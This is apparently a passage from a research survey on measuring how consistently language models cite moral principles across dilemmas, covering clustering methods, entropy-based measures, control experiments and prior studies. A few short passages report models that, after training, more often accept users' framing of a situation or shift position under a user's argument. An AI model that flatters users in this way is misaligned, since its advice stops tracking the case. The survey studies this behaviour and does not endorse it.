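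Findeis and colleagues also warn that quite different constitutions can reproduce the same choices equally well, so a good match doesn't show that anyone used those principles. They note that Kostolansky (2024) independently proposed a method with the same name, which clusters the preferences before writing principles for each cluster.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tried to fix the original method's tendency to produce overly specific principles. When they ran it, one principle was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their first version asks for more general principles and keeps the one nearest the centre of each group instead of a random one. Their second version also groups the preference pairs before generating any principles, by how the two texts in each pair differ in content, style and sentiment.

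The gains were mostly small. On artificial data with known principles, accuracy rose from 92% to 94% with the first version, a difference of one pair in a test set of 50. On pairs with clearly different quality ratings, it rose from 71.2% to 76.2% with the second version, a more convincing gain because it was measured on 500 pairs. On ordinary preference data, it stayed at about 61%.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, rewrote mediocre rules using examples where the rules had succeeded and failed. They also pointed out that a list of principles doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. They compared a language model that followed the whole list with a simple majority vote among the separate principles, and the two agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% with the improved rules. Extracting "need" and "promises" from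 a model's justifications therefore doesn't show which one takes priority when they conflict.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest existing method to what a preference edit requires, because it starts from written reasons. In one of its examples, a user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two replies politely ask what it means. The annotator preferred the longer reply and wrote that the other seemed dismissive. From the choice alone, a model might infer a preference for detail.

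In this method, a language model splits the written reasons and rephrases them as general principles. A program then merges principles whose embeddings exceed a similarity threshold, so nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group. In a survey, 41 of 51 people personally preferred the resulting constitution to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. This doesn't show that the written reasons caused the preference, because half of the preferred constitution's principles came from a separate survey of general values.

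### Adapting the method to a model's own justifications

Inverse Constitutional AI would give misleading results if a researcher applied it unchanged to an edited model. The researcher should replace the guesses in the generation step with the model's justifications and keep the duplicates. If 280 of 300 justifications cite need, subsampling reduces them to a single rule and discards the repetition that shows convergence. Every justification should therefore stay linked to its group.

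Filtering is a bigger danger. Item-specific reasons apply to few dilemmas, so a 10% cutoff would delete most of them and leave a short list. The program would also drop a rule that the model often cites but doesn't follow, such as a fixed phrase about need that it attaches to every choice. Both kinds of reason have to stay in the data because they are evidence against a stable principle.

Testing the grouped principles is still useful as a separate step. Clifford and colleagues define a principle's coverage as the share of cases where it applies, and its accuracy as the share of those cases where it favours the recorded choice. Suppose the retrained model faces 300 dilemmas. "The worse-off person comes first" applies to 250 of them and favours the model's choice in 240, which gives a coverage of 83% and an accuracy of 96%. If the model cites the rule in only 60 of the 250, the rule describes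 its choices well but is not the reason it usually gives. Inverse Constitutional AI would report the rule regardless of how often the model cited it.

### One, three or six principles

The number of principles also depends on how broadly a researcher groups them. The table shows three ways to group six justifications that an edited model might give in six dilemmas.

| Justification | Fine grouping | Medium grouping | Broad grouping |
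|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruth is in constant pain, and the patient in most pain comes first." | Most pain first | Worse-off first | Treat people fairly |
| "Ines sleeps in her car, and people without a home come first." | Homeless first | Worse-off first | Treat people fairly |
| "The school promised Tom the place, and schools should keep their promises." | Keep promises | Keep commitments | Treat people fairly |
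| "The clinic signed an agreement with Lena, and signed agreements are binding." | Honour agreements | Keep commitments | Treat people fairly |
| "Jonas has waited longest, and the longest wait comes first." | Longest wait first | Respect the queue | Treat people fairly |
| "Mira applied first, and the first to apply comes first." | First application first | Respect the queue | Treat people fairly |

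The most common principle covers one in six justifications under the fine grouping, one in three under the medium grouping, and all of them under the broad grouping. Depending on the grouping, a researcher could report from the same data that the model has no consistent principle or that it is perfectly consistent.

A principle must rule out some options, and this helps to decide how broadly to group the rules. Suppose Ruth is worse off but the clinic has promised the treatment to Omar. "Worse-off first" favours Ruth and "keep commitments" favours Omar, but "treat people fairly" fits both choices, so it is too broad. The longest wait and the first application nearly always favour the same person, so separating them adds little. A sensible policy is to merge rules as long as the broader wording still leads to the same choices as the narrower ones, which gives three principles here.

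Some cases remain ambiguous even under this policy. A model that cites pain in the clinic and homelessness in the housing office may hold one rule about the worse-off, or a separate rule for each setting. The researcher can't tell which from the six justifications and would need new dilemmas, such as one about someone who is badly off in another way.

Published groupings vary just as widely. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) extracted 3,307 values from 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and grouped them at three higher levels, with 266, 26 and 5 groups. At the finest level, "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" are separate values. The five top-level groups are practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) tried sorting written rationales into two to six groups. One group in the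 three-group version covers dignity, autonomy, truth, fairness and responsibility, which is broad enough that it could justify almost any choice. The wording of a prompt alone can also change how broad the groups are. In *LLM-MemCluster* (2025), a strict prompt makes a language model merge texts into broader groups, and a relaxed prompt encourages finer ones.

*SCALE* (2026), which groups scientific keywords, offers a less arbitrary way to choose the grouping settings. Its researchers labelled some pairs by hand as belonging together and others as belonging apart, then searched for the settings that best fit those labels. For moral principles, "most pain first" and "homeless first" could be a pair to join, and "need before benefit" and "benefit before need" a pair to separate. Researchers should fix the pairs before they read the edited model's justifications, and group the answers from before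 and after the edit together so that the same labels apply to both. They should also report results for a finer and a coarser grouping, because convergence that appears only at the coarsest level is weak evidence of a principle.

### Errors that create or hide agreement

An LLM judge can be unreliable even when the right answer is obvious. Henneking and Beger had one rate the similarity of two constitutions from 1 to 10, and it gave an average of 5.8 when the two were identical. Clifford and colleagues found that two different models, reading the same principle, agreed about which text it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs about 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models was noise, but some came from different readings of the principle.

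Researchers can screen a judge by first testing it on identical and reworded rules. They can also use judges from different developers and hide from them whether each justification came from before or after the edit. Human checks are still needed, but the usual kind is too lenient. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), two authors reviewed 800 values that GPT-4o had extracted and approved 92% of them. But they saw GPT-4o's label and reasoning, so a plausible label could pass even if another fitted equally well. It would be a stricter test to have people label a sample without seeing the judge's answers.

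Stock phrases can also look like a shared principle. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) describes a group of tweets in which a bot repeats "Check the weather app". The group is easy to name but reveals little beyond the presence of a bot. Phrases about dignity could form a similar group in a model's justifications. One remedy adapts a statistic that Huang and colleagues use to find values that are unusually common in a given context:

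$$r=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_{\text{row}})(1-p_{\text{col}})}}$$

O is the number of times a phrase appears in a context, and E is the number expected if phrase and context were unrelated. The two p terms are the overall shares of the phrase and the context. Huang and colleagues compare tasks, but here the comparison should be between choices rather than topics, since a stable principle should appear in medicine, housing and schooling alike. Suppose a model gives 300 justifications, 240 for choosing the worse-off person and 60 for choosing the better-off one. If "dignity" appears in 200 of them, 160 for the worse-off person, r is 0 and the phrase has no connection to the choice. If "need comes first" appears in 150, 148 of them for the worse-off person, E is 120 and r is about 8.1.

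Topic words cause a different error, in which justifications are grouped by subject instead of by rule. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that the same research abstracts can be grouped by topic, method or dataset. With justifications, a program may group "the patient in most pain comes first" with "the patient who would gain most comes first", because both are about patients, and put the housing version of the need rule in another group. This would hide an opportunistic shift from need to benefit, since both rules would be in the same group. Removing words such as "patient" and "tenant" during the rewording helps, as does clustering only the passage that states the rule. *LLLMs* (2025) does the latter with research papers, clustering the passages that describe a limitation of language models instead of whole abstracts. A researcher can then check whether each group covers several topics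 and whether any group contains rules that would lead to opposite choices.

A fixed list of principles can make different justifications appear to agree. If the list includes "fairness" but has no entry for queues or promises, the judge may label justifications about either as fairness. The list should therefore include "none of these" and "item-specific reason", and researchers should report how often the judge uses them. They can also write justifications that cite ten unrelated rules and have the judge label them. If the judge uses only three labels, the list is producing the apparent agreement.

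## How can convergence on a principle be measured?

Convergence is the degree to which a model's justifications cite the same principle across a set of dilemmas. A researcher can start measuring it by grouping the cited principles and then counting how many justifications cite each one. Suppose an edited model explains 20 choices and cites need 14 times, benefit three times, a promise twice and the queue once. These counts are invented, as are all the numbers below that don't come from a named study.

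### Counting the principles

The simplest measure is the share of justifications that cite the most common principle, here 14 of 20, or 70%. It ignores how the other justifications are split among principles. A model that cited need 14 times and benefit six times would also score 70%, although it used two principles instead of four.

Shannon entropy takes every principle into account. If $p_i$ is the share of justifications that cite principle i, the entropy is

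$$H(P)=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when all justifications cite the same principle and highest when they cite all the principles equally often. Its value is hard to interpret because it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of principles. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the number of equally common principles from eight to sixteen raises entropy only from 3 to 4.

Taking the exponential of the entropy solves this problem by giving the effective number of principles, $e^{H(P)}$. Ecologists use the same measure to count species. The edited model's value is about 2.5, so its justifications are about as varied as if it had cited two and a half principles equally often.

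| Justifications per principle | Share of the most cited | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 14, 6 | 70% | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| 14, 3, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25% | 1.39 | 4 |

An effective number near 1 is not enough to establish a stable principle, because a model that attaches the phrase "do what is fair" to every choice would score exactly 1. The researcher still has to check that the principle supports the choices and rules some options out.

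Grouping item-specific reasons under one label can also distort the count. If the model cites Ruth's sleepless nights, Ines's unheated car and 18 other details, and the judge labels them all "item-specific reason", the effective number is 1, as if the model had given the same reason every time. Each detail should count as its own category, which gives an effective number of 20.

Some justifications cite several principles. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, let people and models select more than one of ten moral principles and compared the selections by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, a selection of "need" and "promise" has an overlap of one third with a selection of "need" and "queue". Machidon and colleagues compared different annotators on the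 same item, but a researcher could measure one model's convergence by averaging the overlap between its selections across pairs of dilemmas.

The Vendi Score measures the diversity of a set of texts without grouping them. *The Vendi Score* (2022) computes it by taking a table K of similarities between all pairs of n texts, dividing the table by n, and taking the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the score's range as 1, when all texts are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar. For two justifications with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the pair counts as about 1.4 principles.

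The score is reliable only if the similarities are accurate. "Need before benefit" and "benefit before need" use the same words, so an embedding model may treat them as nearly identical even though they lead to opposite choices. Grouping the items can also change the score a lot. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measured the variety of 73 website designs with a version of the Vendi Score that gives more weight to common designs, and got 12.0. Sorting the same sites into groups gave 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula.

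Small samples tend to make a model look more convergent than it is, because they miss rare principles. The bootstrap, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, makes this worse because it repeatedly samples the data with replacement, so some justifications appear twice and others drop out. *One Tool, One Taste?* avoided the bootstrap for this reason. It recalculated the score after leaving out one site at a time, which gave a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0, and on random subsets of 66 sites, which gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8.

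### Splitting the total by type of dilemma

The effective number doesn't show whether a model's choice of principle depends on the topic. Suppose one model always cites need in medical dilemmas and the queue in housing dilemmas, while another cites either principle with equal probability in both. If half the dilemmas are medical and half are about housing, both models cite each principle equally often and have an effective number of 2, although only the first model's choice can be predicted from the topic.

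To tell them apart, a researcher can split the entropy into two parts:

$$H(P)=I(P;T)+H(P|T)$$

P is the cited principle and T is the type of dilemma. The mutual information I(P;T) measures how much knowing the type reduces uncertainty about the principle, and the conditional entropy H(P|T) measures the average uncertainty that remains once the type is known. The two sum to 0.69 for both models, but the type of dilemma explains all of this uncertainty for the first model and none for the second.

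Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which is easier to read. The first model has an effective number of 2 between types and 1 within them, and the second has 1 between types and 2 within them.

Most real results would fall in between. Suppose the model that cited its four justifications 14, 3, 2 and 1 times faced ten medical and ten housing dilemmas. In medicine it cited need nine times and benefit once. In housing it cited need five times, benefit and promises twice each, and the queue once. Dilemma type then accounts for 0.14 of the total entropy of 0.91, and the effective number of justifications, 2.5, is the product of about 1.15 between types and 2.17 within them. The within-type figure averages over an effective number of 1.4 in medicine and 3.4 in housing, so it would be worth reporting the figures for both types.

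Mutual information can also arise by chance. If a researcher shuffled the labels "medicine" and "housing" among these 20 justifications, the type would still explain about 0.10 on average, so a value of 0.14 is weak evidence that the topic matters. The problem grows with the number of types. If every dilemma is its own type and the model answers it once, the type explains all the variation by definition. Researchers should compare the observed value with the values from many shuffled versions of the data.

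The choice of types matters as much as the calculation. The opportunistic model described earlier cites benefit when the worse-off person would gain more and need when that person would gain less. If both arrangements are equally common in medicine and housing, splitting the items by who gains more fully explains which principle the model cites, while splitting them by topic explains none of the variation and makes the model look random. A model with a sincere conditional rule could produce the same split, so the researcher also needs the earlier test that holds the case fixed and changes only the option the model favours.

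### Separating item-specific reasons from noise

Variation within a type may come from item-specific reasons or from noise. Repeating the question helps distinguish them. Suppose the model cites Ruth's sleepless nights as its reason for treating her. If the researcher asks the same question 20 times and gets that reason 18 times, the model has a stable reason for this case. If it cites her sleep, her age, her job and her family about equally often, the first answer was weak evidence of a stable reason. Rewording the question also helps, because a reason that is stable under one wording might disappear under another.

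The entropy formula extends to cover these possibilities. If D is the individual dilemma and W is its wording,

$$H(P)=I(P;T)+I(P;D|T)+I(P;W|D)+H(P|D,W)$$

The four terms are the variation between types of dilemma, between dilemmas of the same type, between wordings of the same dilemma, and between repeated answers to the same wording. Item-specific reasons produce large variation between dilemmas of the same type, but little between wordings or repeated answers. A model that picks reasons at random shows large variation between repeated answers.

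Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used the same kind of split for choices, separating the variation between forms of a question from the average variation within a form. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. Every scenario appeared in six forms, made from three question templates and two orders of the options, and they sampled several answers to each form. When variation is high between forms and low within them, the model answers each form confidently but changes its answer when the form changes. Scherrer and colleagues warn that such a model's beliefs are hard to interpret.

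The number of repetitions matters too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) applied the entropy measure from Scherrer and colleagues to four models, with six repeated queries per scenario, and concluded that the models were generally consistent. But six queries can easily miss an occasional change, since a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time would still give six matching answers in 53% of scenarios.

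*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) offers a simple way to subtract sampling noise. The researchers gave nine models three workplace dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in a chemical leak without a manager's approval. Each dilemma had five levels of severity and five wordings per level, and each model answered every combination 100 times. If a model chooses an action at an average rate of p, chance alone should produce a variance of about p(1 − p)/100 between wordings. The researchers subtracted this from the observed variance and attributed the rest to wording.

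The same correction works for the reasons a model cites. Suppose a model cites need in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of its answers to five wordings of Ruth's case. The variance between wordings is 0.05. With 100 answers per wording, sampling accounts for only 0.0025 of that, so nearly all the variation comes from the wording. With ten answers per wording, sampling would account for 0.025, or half.

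Libert and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. These are the largest shifts among many comparisons, and they measure choices, not reasons. Still, they are large enough that a test with one wording per dilemma could badly misjudge a model.

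Their results also show that a single score can hide differences in behavior. The score combines stability across wordings with three other properties, including whether the choice moves in one direction as severity increases. In a dilemma about disclosing a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.80, but Claude almost always disclosed the details, while Kimi withheld them 85–90% of the time, as the company had instructed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical leak and 0.21 in the disclosure dilemma, so its average of 0.61 describes neither result well.

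### SaGE and later measures

Semantic Graph Entropy was an early attempt to measure the consistency of models' moral rules. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection and had a language model, Vicuna-13B, write five paraphrases of each. Eleven models answered the 50,000 paraphrased questions, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered only a tenth of them because the researchers had limited access to those two models. A language model then wrote a rule of thumb for each answer, which was a short general judgment about right and wrong behaviour meant to explain the answer.

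The researchers converted the rules for each question into embeddings and treated them as points in a graph, with links that record how far apart they are. Each rule gets a weight equal to its total similarity to all the rules, including itself, divided by the sum of these totals. The score combines the entropy of the weights with the average distance between the rules:

$$\text{score}=1-\bar d\,\frac{H(w)}{\ln n}$$

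Here $\bar d$ is the average distance, w the weights and n the number of rules. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the work, uses average distance. The formula in the later paper uses average similarity instead. This looks like a misprint, because identical rules would then get a low score, although high scores mean consistency according to the paper.

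Despite its name, the measure depends mostly on average similarity. If four of five rules are identical and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, the entropy is 98% of its maximum and the score is 0.69, almost the same as the average similarity of 0.68. Unlike the effective number of principles, the score doesn't indicate how many rules the model used.

The highest score for rules of thumb was 0.575, for Llama-2-13b-chat, compared with 0.438 for GPT-4 and 0.252 for the smallest model. For whole answers, the highest scores were 0.681 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.641 for GPT-4 in the later paper, but these two scores are swapped in the early version, so it isn't clear which model was more consistent. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that even the best models are morally inconsistent, but a score of 1 is not a realistic standard, because in the early version the paraphrased questions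 themselves scored 0.86, although they were supposed to mean the same thing.

To check the measure, the researchers had annotators judge whether pairs of answers to 500 questions were equivalent. These judgments correlated at 0.592 with scores for rules of thumb and at 0.561 with scores for whole answers, so extracting rules helped slightly. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. As the temperature rose, consistency fell when they repeated the same question but barely changed when they paraphrased it, which suggests that much of the variation came from the wording rather than random sampling.

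*SaGE*'s main limitation for testing an edited model is that it compares paraphrases of one question, not different dilemmas. A model could score well by always citing need for Ruth and always citing the queue for Ines. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only consistency in similar contexts. The rules of thumb may also differ from anything the model said. The prompt that generates them includes an example in which the question is when a losing battle is worth fighting and the answer is never. The example's rule is that cowardice saves you from fights you can't win, but the answer doesn't mention cowardice.

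Later researchers replaced entropy or added to it. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions instead. They asked three fairly small models to answer as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, with three versions of each scenario per stance. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers counted how many pairs of answers contradicted each other. The share reached 78% in some conditions. This method catches contradictions between similarly worded rules that an embedding model might miss, but three answers give only three pairs, so the rate for any one scenario is imprecise.

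*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) measured changes of principle within a single answer. Three models reasoned in four steps, and an LLM judge divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55–58% of transitions between steps. The average entropy was 1.50 to 1.52, or 93–94% of the maximum, which is equivalent to an even split among about 4.5 theories. The researchers interpret this as real engagement with several theories, but the scoring method could produce much of the spread. Their example of how a judge might divide the points is 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, which is equivalent to an even split among 3.6 theories even though one clearly leads.

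They also combined entropy with two measures of switching into a consistency score. It correlated at 0.96 with an LLM's ratings of coherence, but they point out that the LLM had seen the theory labels and been told to penalise switching. Human annotators, who saw no labels, rated consistent, mixed and inconsistent answers almost the same on average, at about 81 out of 100. There is therefore no independent evidence that the score measures coherence.

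*The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (2025) evaluates models continuously without a fixed dataset. In tests on GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek, its ethics scores correlated at −0.81 with toxicity scores. The paper presents this as evidence that moral coherence is a stable characteristic of the models. However, the correlation does not measure convergence, because a model can avoid toxic language while giving a different principle each time.

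### A full test with controls

These measures are good enough for a full test of an edited model, provided that the test includes the right comparisons. Suppose a developer trains a model on the votes of a citizen panel that usually favours the worse-off person, using only the letters of the chosen options. Nobody knows whether the panel members shared a principle. A researcher who wants to know whether the edited model cites one should compare it with four others:

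- The model before the edit. It may already have cited need most of the time, in which case a high share afterwards is no sign of a new principle.
- The unedited model with a prompt that tells it to put the worse-off person first. This shows how much convergence the researcher can expect when the model has the principle in front of it.
- A model trained on labels that a program generated with one known principle, such as "the worse-off person comes first".
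- A model trained on labels with no common principle, for example one coin toss per dilemma. If this model also converges, the cause is the training process, the model's habits or the judge.

The last two models should start from the same copy as the edited one, see the same dilemmas and train on letters alone. The coin-toss model must memorise its labels because they follow no rule, so it may need longer training to reproduce them as reliably. The researcher should also check that none of the candidate principles happens to predict the coin tosses.

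The prompted comparison has some precedent. When Bonagiri and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep a human-written rule of thumb in mind while answering, its consistency score rose from 0.438 to 0.548, a clear improvement but still far from perfect. A prompt can also change which options a model picks. When Huang, Kwak and An told six models to reason within a single ethical theory, the models' accuracy in step-by-step answers fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. The researcher should therefore check the prompted model's choices as well as its reasons.

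The dilemmas have to be balanced so that different principles lead to different choices. The worse-off person should stand to gain more than the other person in half of them and less in the other half. A promise should favour the worse-off person in a third of the dilemmas, the other person in a third and nobody in the rest. With three topics, this makes 18 combinations, and ten dilemmas for each make 180. Two wordings, two orders of the options and ten repetitions would produce 7,200 justifications per model, fewer than the 10,500 trials per model that Libert and colleagues ran. The training dilemmas need the same balance, because otherwise the program's labels could fit a rule of benefit as well as a rule of need.

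The researcher should keep one topic out of training and extend joint grouping and blind judging to all five models. The researcher should also analyze reasons given before the decision separately from those given after it, and repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because a difference between two single models could be due to chance in training.

### What each hypothesis predicts

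The table uses invented numbers to show what five hypotheses might predict for the edited model. The figures are effective numbers, so the first four columns multiply to give the total. "Type" combines the topic with who gains more, and "Wording" includes the order of the options.

| Hypothesis | Type | Dilemma | Wording | Repetition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
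| A different principle for each topic | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Opportunistic shifts | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Item-specific reasons | 4.0 | 12 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 63 |
| Random reasons | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

A model that applies a different principle to each topic and a model that gives random reasons have similar totals, but their variation comes from different sources. Item-specific reasons raise both the figure for dilemma and the figure for type, because a reason that appears in only one dilemma also appears in only one type. The figures alone can't reliably identify opportunism, so the researcher still needs the test that holds the case fixed.

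A researcher can interpret the total by comparing it with the totals for the comparison models. Suppose the effective number is 9 before the edit, 1.3 for the prompted model, 1.6 for the model trained on a known principle, 12 for the model trained on coin tosses, and 4 for the edited model. On a logarithmic scale, the edited model is a little more than halfway from the coin-toss model to the known-principle model. Its training made its reasons more uniform, but less so than training on a single rule would have. If its total were 1.6 and its main principle were need, the edited model would look like one that had learned the rule. The researcher would still have to confirm that need supports the model's choices and that the pattern holds in the topic left out of training.

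A model can converge strongly on one principle without its judgment improving. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose training rewarded the quality of its moral arguments. After training, its verdicts changed less when researchers reordered the material, but it accepted users' framing of a situation more often and identified the morals of fables less accurately. A test of an edited model could include versions of the dilemmas in which the user argues for one side, to see whether the model still cites the same principle.

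If the edited model's reasons are scattered, the most important comparison is with the model trained on a known principle. Suppose that model reliably picks the worse-off person, even in new topics, but explains each choice with a different detail. Scattered reasons then could not show that the edited model lacks a principle, because a model that follows one can also give scattered reasons.

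## How steady are the reasons of models that have not been deliberately edited?

A model's reasons may already vary from item to item before a preference edit. Models that nobody has deliberately edited show how much variation to expect, although developers have trained most of them to give answers that people prefer. Researchers disagree about how steady such models are, partly because some studied the models' reasons and others studied only their choices.

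### Reasons that change with the dilemma

Samway and colleagues gave language models self-driving-car dilemmas that vary the gender, age, social status and fitness of two groups, each with one to five people. The researchers read roughly 100 answers from various models and listed 16 rationales they found. Eight are consequentialist, such as saving the people with the longest left to live, and eight are deontological, such as obeying the law. Most models answered each dilemma five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, labelled each answer with one or more rationales.

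The judge was reasonably accurate against the researchers' own labels. Its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was 0.845, its recall (the share of the correct labels that it found) was 0.859, and its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.82. But the researchers checked it only on reasons that two models gave before deciding. If it labels later explanations differently, that could account for part of the gap between the score before the decision (0.052, or about 53% consequentialist reasons) and the score after it (0.230, or about 62%). The gap appeared in all four demographic topics, so it doesn't come from one unusual set of dilemmas.

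Every model gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were equal in size, and more consequentialist reasons when they were not. This difference was larger in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt to the situation rather than adopt a single moral perspective.

However, a model with a stable, ordered set of principles would show the same pattern. Suppose it follows the rule "save the most lives, and treat people equally when the numbers are equal". The first half doesn't settle the choice between one girl and one elderly woman, so the model would cite equality there and numbers when the groups differ in size. The two schools also overlap. Models that cited equal treatment more often, a deontological reason on the researchers' list, also tended to save the larger group more often. This makes sense if they reason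 that five lives outweigh one because each counts the same.

The topic of the dilemma mattered less than the averages suggest. Before the decision, 68% of reasons were consequentialist in dilemmas about age and 43% in dilemmas about gender. Splitting the entropy of these averages by topic, with the two schools as the only categories, gives an effective number of 1.02 between topics and 1.96 within them. The highest possible total is 2, so nearly all the mixing happens within topics. The averages pool all the models, so they can't show whether each model mixes the two kinds of reason or different models favour different kinds.

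Training a model to reason at length can also change the mix of reasons it gives. Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with similar models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to. Five of the six reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts. The average shift across the six was 0.16, almost as large as the gap between reasons given before and after a decision.

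*Conscience conflict?* used longer and more varied dilemmas. In one, a maid of honour learns that the groom is an embezzler. In another, an engineer can save a collapsing bridge by cutting the power to a hospital. Five open models answered six such dilemmas ten times each, each time choosing one of three actions and explaining why. An annotator sorted the 300 justifications into seven groups, such as duty, care and justice. Utilitarian reasons were common for all the models in the bridge dilemma, while reasons about character dominated in a dilemma about whom to promote. Hota and Jokinen found no consistent ethical orientation in any model.

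Their dilemmas differ so much that a follower of Ross would also cite different duties in them. The way the justifications were grouped may also have made the reasons look more varied. Two justifications for warning the bride both appealed to loyalty or honesty between friends, but the annotator labelled one as virtue and the other as care. Two justifications for reporting a biased car algorithm both mentioned fairness, but one was labelled as duty and the other as justice. No second annotator checked the labels. Some of the reasons also came from the options, one of which included the words "fairness matters".

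### Contradictions within one school of ethics

Nokhiz and colleagues kept the scenario and the school of ethics fixed to rule out legitimate shifts between moral theories. Their prompts covered four scenarios and evoked each school without naming it. The three models had 7 to 20 billion weights and answered each prompt once.

Across all scenarios and schools, 19 of 108 pairs of answers contradicted each other, or 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics. The highest rate for a single scenario under one school was 78%, or seven of nine pairs, with the deontological prompts. In that scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Each model gave only three answers per scenario within a school, so if one answer disagrees with the other two, the model's rate for that scenario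 rises from 0 to 67%.

The prompts also differed in more than wording. In one, the user argued that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, the user argued that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both ended by asking whether "this" was morally correct, but "this" meant lying in one and telling the truth in the other. A model that changed its position may have been yielding to the user's argument, which is a different weakness from answering equivalent questions inconsistently.

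Some of the conflicts are doubtful too. In a worked example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice described the comforting lie as possibly compassionate. In one answer, the morality of the choice depended on motivations and consequences, and in the other it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency because the two statements don't mean the same thing, but statements can differ without contradicting each other. They also acknowledged, however, that comparing pairs for contradictions can miss subtler changes, such as a shift in emphasis. The 18% is therefore a poor guide to how often these models change their reasons.

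### Short choices and long answers

The length of an answer can also affect which values a model seems to hold. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* tested this with 1,360 everyday dilemmas, in which each option came with a list of values. In one, a terminally ill woman decides whether to announce her diagnosis on social media. Honesty and courage are listed under telling people, and privacy and independence under keeping quiet.

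The researchers used the models' short choices to estimate how strongly the models preferred each of 301 values. They did this with TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rank video game players from the results of team matches. They treated each value as a player and each option as a team, so a value rose in rank when the model picked an option that included it. For the long answers, they told each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those based on its most preferred values first. They ranked a value higher if it tended to appear earlier.

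The two rankings barely matched. In five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no correlation was much above 0.2 for answers with ten arguments. Limited tests on two families of larger models gave even lower correlations. Long answers of different lengths also correlated only weakly with one another.

Part of the mismatch is noise, because rankings from repeated long answers to the same prompts correlated at about 0.4 at most. The two methods also measure different things. The short choices are scored with values that the dataset attaches to each option, which may not be the values that led the model to choose it. The long answers show which arguments a model puts first when asked for a ranked list. Even so, if a model's short choices reveal so little about its long explanations before any edit, an edit that uses one-letter answers could change the choices and leave the explanations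 much as they were.

### Choices that break their own order

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this on outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-tier ladder. An invented ladder for the clinic might run from a treatment that barely eases Ruth's pain to one that ends it. Human reviewers revised unclear ladders, and a second model, GPT-5.5, checked whether the order of the tiers was obvious. The researchers kept 100 of 146 ladders.

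Each model then chose between each tier and each of 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and fixed outcome, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve is strictly monotone if the win rate never falls as the tiers improve. The table shows the percentage of strictly monotone curves for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
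|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

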